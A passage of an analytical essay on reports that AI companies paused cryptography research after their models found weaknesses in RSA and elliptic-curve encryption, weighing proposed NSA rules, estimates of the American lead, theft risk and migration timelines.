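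An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose that breaking a key takes 2^112 steps, and a mathematical shortcut cuts this to 2^90, making the attack about four million times easier. But 2^90 is about 10^27, so even if each step took one arithmetic operation, breaking one key would take about 12 times as much computation as a training run of 10^26 operations. A leading AI company might manage that, but a criminal gang could not. A second shortcut could reduce the attack to one that takes little computation.

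Officials haven't said which methods are weak, but there are hints. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common form of public-key cryptography, could be at risk. But the NSA suggested larger keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't change yet, so it probably didn't think RSA was about to fail completely.

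The NSA wants operators to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. A quantum computer could break RSA if anyone built one large enough. OpenAI and Anthropic said the new standards don't share the weaknesses they had found.

On 30 November, Anthropic published separate work on a theoretical attack against the lattice mathematics behind those new standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Anthropic showed its results to the government and outside experts before publishing them, so the pause evidently didn't block all of its cryptography publications. The company may have finished that work before October.

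### The rules under consideration

The NSA has shared its proposals with the companies, according to Reuters' sources. The one most likely to slow research would require a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry. An initial Top Secret clearance takes contractors 243 days on average, about four times as long as Anthropic's pause had lasted by early December. Staff who already have clearances could start sooner, and Reuters doesn't report what level the NSA would require.

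The two-month pause might therefore be only the start of the disruption from the transition. According to the New York Times report that Faisal summarises, the agency wants any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it. But if such a team can start soon, the interruption could end long before most researchers get their clearances. A small team might also be enough if AI does most of the mathematics.

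The citizenship rule for clearances would be a bigger problem, because companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign researchers or reserve the work for Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could even be barred from their own work once the government classified it. Barring them would protect little at first, since they would remember what they had discovered, but the company would lose their help in judging how serious a weakness is and repairing it.

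The NSA is also considering whether to require companies to show it any significant code-breaking finding first. Writing a report takes little time, so the delay would depend on whether researchers had to stop until the agency replied. The requirement also raises a question of trust, because an agency that reads foreign messages has a reason to leave some weaknesses unrepaired. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that with the NSA "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield", as Wheatley reports. In this case the agency called for quick repairs, but outsiders can't tell whether it has kept other weaknesses for its own use.

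A further proposal would limit commercial customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are already tightening their safeguards against this. Such limits hardly slow the companies' own research, but they would burden outside cryptographers and businesses that want to test their own systems. Without them, though, a foreign spy agency could pay for access and wouldn't need to steal anything.

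Reuters couldn't determine whether the government intends any of this as a formal requirement, how it would impose the rules, how widely the NSA planned to apply them or which agency would police them. It also couldn't establish how the NSA would enforce a clearance requirement. Governments often require clearances from contractors on secret projects but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. According to the copy Geo News carried on 7 December, the NSA, Anthropic and Google still hadn't responded to requests for comment.

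A clearance requirement would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. That history is discouraging, but the government then had to restrain anyone who could write encryption software, while for now it only has to restrain the few companies whose models can find weaknesses in encryption. It will lose that advantage once anyone can download a model that can find them.

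OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast broadcast on 6 December that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees it. He called encryption a special case, so his remarks don't amount to support for clearances across AI research.

His position also makes commercial sense. OpenAI had already restricted its own work, and both it and Anthropic had been reluctant to accept lasting limits alone. A request from the NSA to all three companies avoids that problem, at least among American competitors.

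### Sixty days out of ninety

One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The pause covers one field of research, while the 90 days describe the general ability of released models, so Anthropic has not given up two-thirds of the American lead.

Neither company has disclosed how much of its research goes into cryptography. Assuming 2% for illustration, Anthropic would have lost the equivalent of 1.2 days of its total research if those researchers and their chips had sat idle for 60 days. The real loss would be smaller, since both can do other work. Anthropic's general progress continued, as it released Fable 5.2 in November and had an even better model in-house that month.

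The pause could still slow general progress indirectly. OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses while testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. If only people with clearances could run these tests, a shortage of cleared staff could delay the release of an entire model. The field's boundaries are also hard to define. Chen's instruction covered mathematical and algorithmic problems that might break cryptography, and a cautious manager could apply that to much of ordinary mathematics.

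VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These restrictions might matter more than the pause on cryptography research, because holding back an entire model could cost a company far more income. But the company could presumably keep using the model in its own research, and nobody has published how long the delays last.

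Within cryptography, two months could be a serious loss. Nobody has published an estimate of the American lead there, but if it is similar to the six to seven months that Barry found for hacking and other cybersecurity work, the pause has used up just under a third of it. That assumes Chinese companies are working on the same problems and that the NSA isn't continuing the work American companies stopped. The second assumption may be wrong. According to the New York Times, as Faisal summarises it, the agency has spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and keeps the results secret.

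Most people probably don't need a lead in code-breaking either. A bank benefits from American researchers being the first to break its encryption only if they warn it in time to replace the encryption. This helps explain the frustration that Reuters' sources describe among AI researchers and cryptographers, since the companies stopped looking for weaknesses just when people wanted to know how weak the older algorithms were.

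### What two discoveries imply about a third

Soghoian thinks the NSA's effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. GCHQ's experience with public-key cryptography supports him, since outsiders found the same ideas within a few years. This time, two companies made discoveries within months of each other.

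OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, any company with a similar model could probably find them too. If they found different ones, the older methods may have many flaws, and a third company could find one that neither knows about.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance that the next attempt succeeds. If we start with no idea how often attempts succeed, and s out of n have succeeded, the chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2). OpenAI and Anthropic both succeeded, so the chance is 3/4. If Google counts as a third attempt that hasn't succeeded yet, it falls to 3/5. Without Google, if OpenAI and Anthropic influenced each other so much that they count as one attempt, it is 2/3.

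These figures apply only to a company that has equally good models and looks for the weaknesses. Neither company has said which model it used to make its discoveries, so this estimate assumes they required one about as strong as Anthropic's internal model of August. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic were both selling models that scored at least as high on Anthropic's general index. If Chinese models trail released American ones by three months, a Chinese company would have a model that strong around February 2027. With the longer lag for cybersecurity work, it would be May or June. A Chinese company with a better unreleased model could reach that level earlier. General scores are also a poor guide to ability in this particular mathematics, so these dates are very rough.

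Rivals also now know that AI can find weaknesses in encryption, so they know the search is worth the computing power, though they still have to find the method. In October 2026, OpenAI published more than 300 mathematical results from an internal model, and leading cryptographers were already worried that further advances could break encryption, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. The official warning then confirmed that AI had found weaknesses in systems now in use, and Prince's advice pointed to RSA and elliptic curves.

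OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree with at least part of Soghoian's argument. In a statement they discussed closely with the government, they pointed out that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that week that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Theft and the time needed for repairs

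Officials mainly fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to crack encryption. Soghoian's argument doesn't resolve that concern, because a theft could give China an attack earlier even if it would eventually find one. A mathematical shortcut, like a brief training insight, could leak in a single conversation. The companies are largely responsible for their own security, and outside researchers had got into OpenAI's shared code repository in less than three days.

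Stopping the research protects against theft more reliably than guarding it does, because a spy can't steal an attack that nobody has worked out. But the companies already have their first findings and the models that produced them, and someone who stole the model weights could resume the research where the Americans had stopped. Pausing the research therefore does little good unless the weights are also secure.

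The value of a delay depends on how quickly organisations replace their old encryption. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier. On the rough dates above, that is about when a Chinese company might have a strong enough model. The US government is much slower. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

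A pause of a few months could therefore protect the fastest companies, but on the government's own timetable the secret would have to last at least until 2030. In 1970, the Pentagon's task force on secrecy advised against counting on vital information to stay secret for more than a year, and its members weren't considering rivals who could use AI to work on the same problem.

Replacing encryption also can't protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it. For those messages, every month without a working attack helps, because many secrets matter less as they age. This is probably the best reason to keep the most dangerous findings from spreading, even if others will eventually make them.

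It is a weaker reason to stop all the research. An organisation with thousands of systems can't replace them all at once, so it needs to know which are in most danger. If the small team the NSA wants can identify those, the companies could resume the useful part of the work while most of their researchers wait for clearances.
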